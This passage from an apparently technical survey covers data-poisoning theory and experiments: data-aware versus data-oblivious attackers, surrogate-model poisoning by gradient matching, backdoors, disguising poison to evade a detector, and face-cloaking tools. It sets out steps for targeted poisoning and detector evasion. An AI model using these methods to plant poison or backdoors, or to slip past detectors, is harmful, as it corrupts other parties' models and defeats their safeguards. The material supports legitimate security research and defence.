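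Deng and colleagues concluded that training data can be worth keeping secret for security as well as privacy. Several organisations can already train a joint model using cryptographic protocols that show each of them only its own data. A malicious participant would then be data-oblivious towards everyone else's records, even if its own came from the same distribution. This attacker knows how everything works and lacks only the outcome of a random draw, just as a codebreaker may know the cipher but not the key. The defence therefore avoids a common objection from security engineers, who tend to distrust defences that rely on hiding how a system works. By contrast, the guarantees of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect a model, hold even against an attacker who has seen all the data.

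### A random subset of a larger sample

The data-aware attacker exploits an accident in one particular sample. A learner can respond by creating a new accident after the attacker has moved.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. An algorithm takes a series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 flips, an attacker who sees them and can change 1% of them can always force a "yes" or a "no". An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly beforehand leaves the chance of a "yes" at about 1%. If the learner instead collects a million flips, of which the attacker may again change 1%, and runs the algorithm on 10,000 chosen at random, the chance of a "yes" returns to about 1%. The attacker can still fix the total number of heads in the million, but the number in the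 random subset has a standard deviation of about 50.

Blanc and colleagues conjectured that this step, called subsampling, works for every algorithm and every reasonable type of corruption if the original sample is large enough. They proved it for attackers who only add examples. They also showed that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, need no subsampling because an attacker gains almost no advantage against them by seeing the sample. For the remaining cases, they showed that if any method can make a data-aware attacker no more dangerous than a data-oblivious one, subsampling can too, with a sample whose size is roughly the square of what the other method needs.

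Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the conjecture in general. Their title uses "adaptive" in yet another sense, for an attacker who sees the sample and then acts once. In this report's terms, the theorem compares data-aware with data-oblivious attackers.

Blanc and Valiant describe what an attacker may do with a cost function. For any two possible examples $x$ and $y$, $\rho(x, y)$ is the price of changing $x$ into $y$. Leaving an example alone is free, and a forbidden change has an infinite price. The data-aware attacker sees the clean sample $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and may replace it with any $S'_1, \dots, S'_n$ for which

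$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(S_i, S'_i) \le 1.$$

The data-oblivious attacker instead replaces the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, and the learner draws its sample from that. The attacker must be able to pair each draw $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$ with a draw $x'$ from $\mathcal{D}'$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(x, x')] \le 1.$$

Changing a given example uses the same amount of budget for either attacker. The data-aware attacker uses its budget on the examples actually drawn, while the data-oblivious attacker must decide how to change each possible example before it knows which ones will be drawn.

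The costs assigned to different changes determine the kind of attack. If every change costs $1/\eta$, the data-aware attacker can alter up to a fraction $\eta$ of the sample. With $\eta = 0.05$, for instance, each change costs 20, so the attacker can change at most one example in twenty while keeping the average cost per example within 1. If deleting an example costs $1/\eta$ and every other change is forbidden, the attacker can only delete examples. Other costs describe an attacker who can change labels but not inputs, or who can only add examples.

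Now take any algorithm $A$ that uses $n$ examples. The modified algorithm $A'$ asks for $m$ examples, all of which the attacker can see and corrupt within its budget, and then runs $A$ on $n$ of them chosen at random. Blanc and Valiant proved that it is enough to take

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

With a sample of this size, a data-aware attacker's best chance of causing any chosen outcome against $A'$, such as a wrong answer, is within $\varepsilon$ of a data-oblivious attacker's best chance against $A$. The degree $d$ is the number of values a single example can end up with. For an attacker who only deletes, $d$ is 2, since each example is either kept or removed. For one who can substitute anything, $d$ is the number of possible examples, and $\ln d$ is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to write one down. $A'$ runs in a reasonable time if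 $A$ does.

The main difficulty in the proof is that a data-aware attacker can make the examples depend on one another. Suppose it may change half of a set of fair coin flips. It can look at the flips and turn over whichever side is in the minority, so that the learner sees all heads half the time and all tails the other half. No single biased coin produces this result, but a data-oblivious attacker can produce exactly the same one by tossing its own coin to choose between an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin. Blanc and Valiant showed that, after subsampling, every data-aware attack is close to a random mixture of data-oblivious ones. The mixture's success rate is the average of the success rates of its parts, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture.

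To find the mixture, they fix the values of a modest number of randomly chosen examples in the corrupted sample. A small random subset of the remaining examples is then distributed almost as if the learner had drawn each one independently from a single distribution. They must then check that the data-oblivious attacker can produce that distribution within its corruption limit.

### Problems that need the extra data

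"Equivalent up to polynomial factors" still allows an enormous difference in practice. For the 187 smokers, $n^4$ is about 1.2 billion, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 multiplies that by 10,000, so the bound is more than ten trillion patients, even before the factor $(\ln d)^2$. This is an upper limit, and many problems may need far less data, but some need much more than they would against a data-oblivious attacker.

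In a simple example from Blanc and Valiant, a learner must estimate the size of an unknown subset of $N$ possible values from uniform draws. It can do this by looking for repeats, as in the birthday problem. If the subset has $K$ values, repeats become likely after roughly $\sqrt{K}$ draws. A data-oblivious attacker who removes half of the distribution in advance cannot prevent this, because draws from a smaller set repeat sooner. A data-aware attacker who may delete half of the sample can delete the duplicates. The learner then sees only distinct values, whether the subset is large or several times smaller, until the sample is nearly as large as the subset. When $N$ is 1,000,000, the learner needs about a thousand draws against the data-oblivious attacker and about a million against the data-aware one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

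Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers in a more standard problem. The learner receives points in $p$ dimensions from a Gaussian distribution and must decide whether its centre is at zero or at least a distance $\alpha$ away. The usual test adds up the points and checks whether the sum is longer than expected by chance. An attacker can spoil the test by adding points in the same direction as the sum of the clean points, or in the opposite direction. A data-aware attacker can compute that direction, but a data-oblivious one has to choose its points without seeing the clean ones, so their correlation with the random part of the clean sum is only about $1/\sqrt{p}$.

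If the attacker corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the sample, the number of points needed against the data-aware attacker is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{p\,\eta^2}{\alpha^4}\right),$$

and against the data-oblivious attacker it is

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{p\,\eta^3}{\alpha^4},\; \min\left(\frac{p^{2/3}\eta^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\; \frac{p\,\eta}{\alpha^2}\right)\right).$$

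When the number of dimensions is very large compared with $1/\alpha$ and $1/\eta$, the dominant terms in the required sample size are $p\eta^2/\alpha^4$ for the data-aware attacker and $p\eta^3/\alpha^4$ for the attacker who cannot see the data. The data-aware attacker then forces the learner to collect $1/\eta$ times as many points, or 100 times as many if 1% of the sample is corrupt. The gap remains even if the data-aware attacker can only add points, not delete them.

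However, the test that exploits the attacker's ignorance takes an impractical amount of computing. Canonne and colleagues also found a fast test that works against the data-aware attacker, and gave strong evidence that no fast test can use fewer points, even against the data-oblivious one. A learner with ordinary computers may therefore gain nothing from secrecy on this problem. If the learner wants to estimate the centre instead of testing whether it is zero, it needs about $p/\alpha^2$ points against either attacker, so secrecy makes no difference.

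A learner's own defences can also undo the benefit of hiding its training data. Many robust methods use the whole sample to find and remove suspicious points. They also remove some clean points, and which ones they remove depends on the poison, so the remaining clean points are no longer independent of it. Canonne and colleagues avoided this by splitting the sample in two and using one half to decide what to remove from the other.

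In simpler problems, seeing the sample helps an attacker very little. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, considered a learner who must decide which of two known distributions produced its data. Up to a constant factor, a data-aware attacker forces the learner to collect no more data than a data-oblivious attacker with a slightly larger budget, say 1% larger. That small difference in budget can still matter, because they also found pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in the budget greatly increases the data needed.

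At the other extreme, no amount of data is enough. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied a family of distributions over infinitely many values. Each distribution usually produces the same uninformative value, sometimes produces a number drawn uniformly from a hidden finite set, and rarely produces a marker that identifies the set. Without an attacker, the learner only has to wait for a marker. Earlier work had shown that any family learnable from clean data remains learnable when a data-oblivious attacker adds examples.

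A data-aware attacker defeats the learner by looking at the numbers in the sample, picking a much smaller set that contains all of them, and adding markers for that set. The learner then has markers for two sets and cannot determine which are genuine, because the sample would look the same if the smaller set were the true one and the attacker had added markers for the larger. A data-oblivious attacker would have to choose the smaller set before knowing which numbers it must contain. Collecting more data does not help, since the family includes sets large enough for the attack to work on a sample of any size.

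This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, because the sample size the theorem requires grows with $\ln d$, and $d$ is infinite for an attacker who can add any of infinitely many values. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as somewhat contrived. Real computers store examples in a finite number of bits, so $d$ is finite in practice, though it may be huge.

An attacker who sees the data may also be able to choose which examples to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared an attacker who controls a random fraction of the examples with one who sees the whole sample and then picks which examples to corrupt. If the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, the choice hardly matters, because whenever an efficient algorithm can withstand the first attacker, another can withstand the second at the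 same rate of corruption, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be as large as you like. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any multiple, such as 100, there are problems in which efficient algorithms tolerate that many times as much corruption from the first attacker as from the second. Blanc and Valiant's theorem does not rule this out, because it compares attackers under the same limits on what they can change, whereas here only the second attacker can choose which clean examples to remove.

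### Which learners benefit from secrecy

Deng and colleagues recommended keeping training data secret, while Blanc and Valiant concluded that private data are not much more robust than public data. The theorems support both conclusions because they allow the learner different responses. Deng and colleagues fix the algorithm and the number of rows, and ask what happens when the attacker sees those rows. Blanc and Valiant let the learner collect more data and run its algorithm on a random subset.

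Blanc, Lange and colleagues pointed out that the LASSO method would withstand the data-aware attack if it subsampled first. The attacker can still search all $m$ rows for the column with the largest chance correlation. But LASSO then runs on only $n$ of those rows, where a different column is likely to have the largest correlation, so the attacker has to guess which one. The learner draws the subsample after the attacker has acted, so nobody can leak it beforehand.

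The two theorems also limit the attacker differently. Deng and colleagues allow a fixed number of poisoned rows, whereas Blanc and Valiant allow a share of the sample, so their attacker can poison more rows when the learner collects more data. If the attacker can poison only $k$ rows in total, those rows make up a smaller share of a larger sample, and a random subset of $n$ out of $m$ rows contains only about $kn/m$ of them. Subsampling then hides which rows the learner will use and also reduces the number of poisoned rows among them.

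Secrecy is therefore most useful to a learner who cannot get more data. A hospital with 187 patients has too little data to subsample, but according to Deng and colleagues' results, an attacker who obtained half its records might still not know which gene to target. A company with far more records than its model needs could discard most of them at random and worry less about who has seen the originals. It would still have to choose which records to keep after the attacker's last chance to insert poison, and keep that choice secret.

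That condition fails if the attacker can see the trained model and add more poison before the next round. The model carries some information about which rows the learner chose, so the secret may start to leak as soon as training ends. Neither theorem covers this attacker, since both assume the attacker acts only once.

With LASSO, however, an attacker cannot tell from the weights alone which excluded features narrowly missed selection, because every excluded feature has a weight of exactly zero. In Deng and colleagues' Gaussian problem, the irrelevant columns are interchangeable, so an attacker who reads all the weights but has not seen the rows still has to guess which column to attack.

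## Image classifiers poisoned with the help of a substitute model

An attacker with LASSO's training data can calculate how many poisoned rows it needs from a single column of numbers. With neural networks, the only reliable way to learn what a poisoned picture does is to train a network on it. The attacker cannot train the victim's network, so it trains its own, called a surrogate model, and designs poison that works on the surrogate. Poison that also works on the victim is said to transfer.

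Suppose the attacker wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a dog as a cat. It proceeds as follows.

1. It trains a surrogate on the victim's pictures, or on similar ones.
2. It takes a few hundred ordinary pictures of cats, correctly labelled.
3. It alters their pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until a surrogate that trains on them calls the dog a cat.
4. It plants the pictures where the victim collects data.

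The victim then trains its own network from its own random starting point. Someone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong, because every poisoned picture still shows a cat.

### Approximating the victim's training

The third step, solving the two-level problem of the static game, is the hard one. Some simple models have an exact formula for how the poison changes the trained parameters, but neural networks do not, so the attacker needs an approximation. Lu and colleagues describe three approximations that earlier attacks used.

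One approach is to follow the training for only a few steps. Each step is ordinary arithmetic:

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(D \cup P, \theta_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After $k$ steps, $\theta_k$ is one long formula that contains the poison $k$ times, and the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the outcome. The attacker ignores whatever training does after step $k$. Some attacks repeat the calculation on several surrogates and average the results.

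Gradient matching simplifies further by holding the surrogate's parameters fixed. Let $x_t$ be the target picture and $y_p$ the wrong label the attacker wants for it. The attacker computes two gradients on the surrogate:

$$g_{\text{goal}} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_p; \theta), \qquad g_{\text{poison}} = \nabla_\theta\, L(P, \theta).$$

Moving the parameters against $g_{\text{goal}}$ would make the network more inclined to give the wrong answer. The victim never trains on the target picture, but it does train on the poison, and each step on the poison moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{poison}}$. To a first approximation, that step changes the loss on the wrong answer by

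$$-\eta\; g_{\text{goal}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}.$$

The attacker therefore alters the pixels until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. In a network with two parameters, the gradients might be $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$. Their dot product is 24, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the wrong answer by about 0.24.

In the third method, the attacker first finds parameters that behave as it wants, usually by training a copy on many wrongly labelled examples. It then looks for a small amount of poison that would make those parameters fit the training data well. Lu and colleagues point out that suitable parameters are hard to find for neural networks, which seem to withstand wrong labels fairly well, and that the victim's training is not guaranteed to reach them.

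### Why poison may fail to transfer

For a gradient-matching attack to transfer, the gradient of the training loss on the poison and the gradient of the attacker's loss must still point the same way when both are computed on the victim. The victim's parameters need not resemble the surrogate's. If the two gradients on the victim are $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, their dot product is zero and the poison has no effect.

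A different random seed gives different parameters, and so different gradients. A different architecture can also make the network rely on different features of a picture, so a cat altered to resemble the dog in the surrogate's internal representation may not resemble it in the victim's. All three approximations also add error because they ignore some of the ways the poison changes training.

Xu and colleagues assumed their attacker knows the victim's architecture and training scheme because, according to an earlier benchmark they cite, attacks that rely on substitute models perform much worse. Lu and colleagues found that attacks designed with knowledge of the training data, but not of the model or training procedure, often fail to lower the overall accuracy of deep networks.

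Backdoors can transfer more easily because the attacker controls both the poison and the trigger in the later input. *The Eminence in Shadow* presents a backdoor that succeeds at least 90% of the time when at most 0.01% of the training data is poisoned, or five pictures in a set of 50,000. The attack uses mislabelled pictures from the sparse region between two classes, where a few examples can move the boundary a long way. That region is similar across architectures, and the backdoor also worked on models it was not designed for.

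### Removing one kind of knowledge at a time

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: the features, algorithm and training instances the attacker knows, and its leverage, meaning the features it can change. Separating these dimensions makes it possible to identify which piece of missing knowledge weakens an attack, which the labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not. For example, an antivirus maker might use a well-known algorithm but keep some of its features secret.

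They tested the framework with a targeted attack called StingRay, which chooses pictures that already have the desired label and alters them so that their features in a middle layer of the surrogate resemble the target's. The victim was a small network with 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They chose 100 target pictures, allowed up to 64 poisoned pictures for each, and counted how often the attack worked on the surrogate and on the victim.

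The attacker with full knowledge succeeded on its own copy of the model for 78% of the targets, but on the victim for only 70%. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which processed the examples in a varying order and so produced different parameters from the same data. Some attacks that failed on the copy would have worked on the victim, so the attacker would have reached 74% if it had launched every attack instead of only those that succeeded on the copy.

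Not knowing the architecture made little difference to the success rate. The attacker succeeded on the victim for 65% of the targets when the surrogate had one layer fewer, and for 67% when it was narrower. With 100 targets, differences of this size could easily be chance. However, the attacker became worse at estimating its success rate. With the shallower surrogate, its estimate was 83%, which was 18 percentage points too high.

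StingRay's test conditions favored the attacker. The victim network had already finished training on clean pictures before the poison was added, and the poison then made up between an eighth and all of each batch, whichever proportion worked best. The results are therefore weak evidence about a network that trains from scratch on data containing a few poisoned pictures.

The same attack gave very different results against an Android malware detector. The attacker wanted one malicious app to pass as harmless, and could add up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training data. With full knowledge, the attacker succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attacks. The success rate fell to 12% when the surrogate lacked 40% of the features and to 3% when it lacked 80%, although the surrogate predicted success in more than three-quarters of cases at both levels. Against the image classifier, the attacker still had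 success rates of 63% and 71% when the outer parts of the pictures were hidden. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, whereas one permission in an app may reveal little about another.

Full knowledge also let the malware attacker predict its results exactly, with a 50% success rate on both its copy and the victim. The detector was a linear classifier, which normally ends up with the same parameters whatever the order of the training examples. An attacker who knows the data can therefore compute everything it would see by watching the victim. The image attacker could not, and its prediction was off by eight points, a small example of the uncertainty that makes watching worthwhile.

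Success also depended on how many features the attacker could change. A malware attacker who knew everything but could change only about 40% of the features succeeded in 32% of its attacks.

### Making a network forget an earlier task

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested an attacker that could read the victim's parameters between rounds of poisoning, which none of Suciu and colleagues' attackers could do. The victims were continual learners, networks that learn a series of tasks without keeping the old data. Such networks tend to forget earlier tasks. To counter this, some limit changes to the parameters that mattered most for those tasks, while others train a second network to generate imitations of the old examples and mix these into the new data.

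The attacker poisoned the fourth and fifth of five tasks to make the network forget the first. The attacker computed the gradient that mislabelled examples from the first task would produce, then altered correctly labelled images from the later tasks until their gradient matched it.

Liu and Ditzler's white-box attacker knows the model's parameters after the previous task and has the first task's data. It poisons two tasks in succession, so the attack is a short dynamic game. Their gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and trains a surrogate model on a separate sample from the first task. Their black-box attacker uses a surrogate with a different architecture.

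The table compares these attackers with those of Suciu and colleagues. The figures for continual learners are for networks that generate imitations of old data, with 5% of the later tasks poisoned.

| Study, task and measure | Best-informed attacker | Same type of model, different data | Different model or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu and colleagues, pictures: successful attacks | 70% | 62% and 69% | 65% and 67% |
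| Suciu and colleagues, malware: successful attacks | 50% | 21% and 29% | 33% and 35% |
| Liu and Ditzler, rotated digits: accuracy lost on first task | 9.9 points | 8.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Liu and Ditzler, house numbers: accuracy lost on first task | 11.2 points | 9.2 points | 12.2 points |

Of the best-informed attackers in the table, only Liu and Ditzler's reads the model's parameters during training. Suciu and colleagues' attacker knows the features, the algorithm and all the training examples, but works from its own copy of the model. Liu and Ditzler's less informed attackers lack both the parameters and the original data of the first task, so the table shows the combined value of data and parameters.

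That combined value was small. On the house numbers, the black-box attack did the most damage at every level of poisoning Liu and Ditzler tried, though by margins that could be due to chance. Their statement that the white-box attack did the most damage is therefore not true of all their results.

One likely reason is that the method does not rely on a single set of parameters. After each round of changes to the pictures, the attacker trains its copy on them and continues from the new parameters, so the poison has to work at many stages of training. The white-box attacker also went without much that might have helped it. Liu and Ditzler did not give it the record of which parameters the victim protects or the network that generates old examples, and it did not plan its poison for the fourth task with the fifth in mind. Their results show that this method gains little from reading the parameters,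 though a better policy might gain more.

The attacker did far more damage when allowed to use wrong labels. Inserting wrongly labelled digits from the first task, again as 5% of the data, cut accuracy on that task from 93.3% to 16.5%. This attack needs no surrogate model, but it is easier to detect. On a simplified version of the task with two digits, a filter that discarded the 5% of examples furthest from their class average removed 98.5% of the wrongly labelled digits but only 7.8% of the subtly altered pictures.

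### Which picture the attacker wants misclassified

The choice of target can matter more than anything the attacker knows about the victim. Xu and colleagues found that their attacks worked far more often on some pictures of planes than on others, and looked for a way to predict which pictures would be hard to attack. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starts and recorded how each network classified every test picture after each of 40 passes through the data. The share of correct classifications for a picture measures how consistently the networks recognise it.

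They then took the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady pictures in each of ten classes and attacked each picture with gradient matching, once for each combination of nine wrong classes and eight random starts, for a total of 72,000 attacks. In the plane class, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the steadiest pictures and 93.83% of the time on the least steady.

Some of that difference has little to do with poison, because networks often misclassify the least steady pictures even without it. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong class, a clean network already put the picture in that wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from a later analysis.

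The measure also separates extremes much better than it ranks ordinary pictures. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, although it reached −0.511 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the pattern reversed. Gradient matching succeeded against the steadiest pictures in 66% and 78% of trials for two wrong classes, but against the least steady in only 25% and 53%. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too few examples per class to learn the classes properly, which made their predictions during training unreliable.

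The steady pictures remained harder to attack even with more poison. In a smaller test with ten pictures of each kind, raising the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate on steady pictures only from 64% to 73%. On unsteady pictures, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for a 70% success rate.

An attacker who can choose among several targets can use this measure without any access to the victim, since it needs only networks that the attacker trains. An attacker with a fixed target cannot, and may have more to gain from seeing the victim's parameters. Gradient matching succeeds about 94% of the time against the least steady planes, so seeing the parameters could add at most six percentage points. Against the steadiest planes it could add up to almost 53, though some of those attacks may be impossible within the budget whatever the attacker knows.

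### Getting past a detector

A defender can also search the training data for poison, and an attacker who expects this can prepare for it. This attacker is adaptive only in knowing the defence. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested in *ASSET* how much such preparation helps against their own detector.

The detector needs a small set of pictures known to be clean (1,000 in the main tests). It trains a network to have a low loss on these pictures and a high loss on suspicious pictures from the training set. Clean training pictures resemble the known clean ones, so their loss stays low even though training also pushes it up. The loss on poisoned pictures rises, and the detector removes pictures with a high loss.

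To evade the detector, the attacker runs all of it on its own computer, then alters each poisoned picture in 100 small steps to lower its loss. Pan and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the detector's design, the data, the clean pictures and the architectures of all the networks. Their gray-box attacker knows everything except the architectures. It prepared its poison on a ResNet-18 network, while the defender used VGG-16. In both cases the defender trained a new detector on the altered data, so even the white-box attacker had to work with a substitute and never saw the parameters of the detector it had to evade.

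Pan and colleagues tried this with seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the seven, with the range for detection in brackets.

| Attacker | Poison detected | Backdoor success without the detector | Backdoor success with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 95.8% (90.7–100%) | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| Aware, wrong architecture | 95.5% (83.4–100%) | 56.0% | 4.5% |
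| Aware, right architecture | 66.8% (36.0–98.1%) | 65.3% | 18.4% |

Knowing how the detector worked barely helped an attacker who guessed the wrong architecture. The disguise did not fool the new detector, and it made the backdoors work much less often even when no one tried to detect them. However, part of the difference between the two attackers who knew about the detector may come from VGG-16, because Pan and colleagues changed the defender's network along with the attacker's knowledge. They also tested only one mismatch between the guessed and actual architectures, and an attacker unsure of the architecture could prepare its poison against several at once.

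With the right architecture, the results varied greatly between backdoors. The simplest, a small visible patch called BadNets, still worked 58.3% of the time after the detector had removed what it found, compared with 2.7% without the disguise.

Narcissus is a subtle backdoor that defeated all seven earlier detectors in Pan and colleagues' comparison. Once disguised, it was also the hardest attack for their own detector to find, with only 36% of the poison detected. But the disguise ruined the trigger, cutting the success rate from 99.7% to 25.3% without any detector and to 5.5% with one. If the study had reported only how much poison the detector found, Narcissus would have looked like the most dangerous of the seven attacks.

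The defender could then train the network to unlearn the pictures the detector had flagged. This reduced the success rate of every white-box attack to about 3% or less, but it lowered the network's accuracy when the detector flagged clean pictures by mistake. In one case the detector flagged 37% of the clean pictures, and unlearning them cut accuracy from 94% to 71%.

Against Pan and colleagues' detector, the most successful backdoor from an unaware attacker worked 9.7% of the time. The aware attacker raised that to 58.3% without any feedback from the victim, so testing only unaware attackers would have understated how well a backdoor could work.

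Abad and colleagues write that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about them, and that they test the vast majority only against outdated attacks that rely on wrong labels. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST's handwritten digits, but only about 20% on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. In over 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 defences, Abad and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially on harder datasets and against stealthy attackers who knew the defence.

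## Altered photos against facial recognition

Private individuals can also use data poisoning to protect themselves, and the victim is then whoever collects their data. Clearview AI copied more than three billion photos from the internet without consent and used them to build a system that can identify millions of people. Since 2020, researchers have released free tools that alter a person's photos before they go online, so that a system built on those photos will not recognise the person later.

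Large facial-recognition systems usually rely on a feature extractor rather than a separate model of each person. The extractor is a neural network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for two photos of the same person. The operator runs its named photos through the extractor and stores their features. To identify a new photo, such as a frame from a security camera, the system finds the stored photo with the closest features and returns the name attached to it. Users can alter the photos they post but not the ones that cameras take of them.

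### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photo

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a tool that makes a person look like someone else to an extractor, though not to the human eye. Let $\Phi$ be an extractor that the user has, $x$ the user's photo, and $x_T$ a photo of a person with very different features. Fawkes searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x + \delta)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho,$$

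where the limit $\rho$ keeps the change hard to see. A model that trains on the altered photos links the user's name to features near those of the other person. An unaltered photo of the user then lies closer to some third person, whose name the model returns. This works better when the model knows more people. The success rate rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

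The user does not know which extractor the company has, so Fawkes uses a surrogate to compute the changes to the photos. Shan and colleagues trained the surrogate to withstand small changes, expecting that changes which fool such a network will fool most others. In their tests, the altered photos protected the user at least 95% of the time against other extractors. Altered photos also protected one of the researchers completely against commercial systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

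Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LowKey* that that commercial test used only 50 stored photos. They ran a larger one, in which 100 of 530 people protected their photos. When those people used Fawkes, Amazon's system still identified 77.5% of their new photos with its first guess and Microsoft's identified 74.2%, compared with 93.7% and 90.5% without protection. With LowKey, the researchers' own tool, the figures were 0.6% and 0.1%.

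LowKey moves a photo's features as far as possible from the original's, without moving them toward another person's. It does this for four feature-extraction networks at once, and for both a sharp and a blurred copy, so that blurring the photo does not remove the protection. When Cherepanova and colleagues designed the changes on a single network, some other networks still placed the right person among the 50 closest matches in up to 53% of trials. When they used all four, networks outside the group did so in at most 4.2% of trials.

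### The company moves last

These tests follow the static game, which the user wins if the company's model misidentifies an unaltered photo. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this game ends too early, because people keep posting photos and companies keep collecting them.

In their dynamic game, the user posts newly altered photos in each round, and the company adds them to its collection. Both may change their methods between rounds, and the company may train on any photos it has collected so far. The company can therefore choose a new training method after seeing the poison and apply it to old data, whereas the learner in the dynamic game at the start of this report followed a fixed update rule.

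That choice allows what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a retroactive defence. Suppose that in 2026 the company finds a method that resists every tool people used before 2024. It can train on the photos from before 2024, ignore newer ones, and recognise the same people. A user who switches to a better tool in 2025 gains nothing, because the company does not need the new photos.

The user also knows less than the company. The company keeps its model private, so users cannot tell whether their altered photos worked. But the tools that alter photos have to be public for ordinary people to use them, so the company can run them on as many photos as it likes.

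### Adapting to the tool, or just waiting

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, one celebrity played the user and altered all the photos that the company would collect, about 70% of the total. The company tried to identify the remaining, unaltered photos by finding the closest match. The researchers repeated this with 20 users and averaged the error rates. They tested Fawkes versions 0.3, from July 2020, and 1.0, from April 2021.

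| Company's extractor | User's stored photos | Error rate on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace, no defence | unaltered | 8% |
| WebFace, no defence | altered with Fawkes or LowKey | 55–77% |
| WebFace, retrained to resist the tools | altered with Fawkes or LowKey | no higher than for the average user |
| Celeb1M | all altered with Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | half with Fawkes 0.3, half with 1.0 | 6% |
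| CLIP, adapted to faces | unaltered | 8% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | altered with LowKey | 16% |

A company that adapts to the tools retrained the WebFace extractor. The company ran the tools on photos of up to 265 other people, then trained the extractor to give the altered and unaltered photos of each person the same name. It did not need to know how the tools worked internally, and the training carried over to users whose photos the extractor had never seen.

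A company can also train a detector to find altered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained one on altered and unaltered photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. The company can then discard the flagged photos and keep any unaltered ones of the same person. One unaltered photo may be enough to identify someone, since the system only needs one close match. But a detector trained on one tool may miss photos altered with another. The one trained on photos altered with LowKey caught only 43.9% of those altered with Fawkes.

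The other strategy is to wait for better extractors, without studying the tools. Fawkes 1.0 worked against several older extractors but failed against MagFace, from March 2021. It also failed against CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021 and that the researchers adapted to faces. LowKey still worked against MagFace. It doubled the adapted CLIP's error rate, but the system still recognised LowKey users in 84% of photos.

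The adapted CLIP was slightly less accurate on ordinary photos than the best extractors, so a company might not want to use it for every search just to identify a few people with altered photos. It can instead use its most accurate extractor first and turn to the robust one only when the closest match is poor, which happened with fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. Two users could counter this by making one's photos resemble the other's, so that the first extractor finds a close but wrong match. The company could then check whether the matching photo is altered.

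The Celeb1M results show that access to the model may help users very little. Fawkes 1.0 designs its changes using the Celeb1M extractor, so its users had the access a white-box attacker would want, and they were unrecognisable when all their photos were altered this way. But when half the photos were altered with the older version, which does not fool Celeb1M, the error rate was 6%. Users with daily access to the company's extractor could perfect their next photo, but they could not change the ones the company already had.

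### Can better tools win the protection back?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that no arms race can follow. Let $X_1, \dots, X_t$ be the photos the company has collected by round $t$, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ the training methods known by then. The lowest error rate it can reach is

$$e_t = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}_t,\; S \subseteq \{1, \dots, t\}} \text{err}(A, X_S),$$

where $S$ is the set of rounds whose photos it uses. Each round adds methods and photos without removing any, so $e_{t+1} \le e_t$. The user's protection can only get weaker. If a new method had a 20% chance of breaking it each year, the chance that it survived ten years would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

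The inequality depends on an old photo staying as useful as it was. For adults this is nearly true, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a model trained on photos of people at 20 could reliably recognise them at 30. Children's faces change faster, so their old photos become less useful sooner. The argument also depends on the company keeping its photos, which a law could forbid, and on its being able to tell which method works best. It can do this by running the public tools on photos of people whose identities it already knows.

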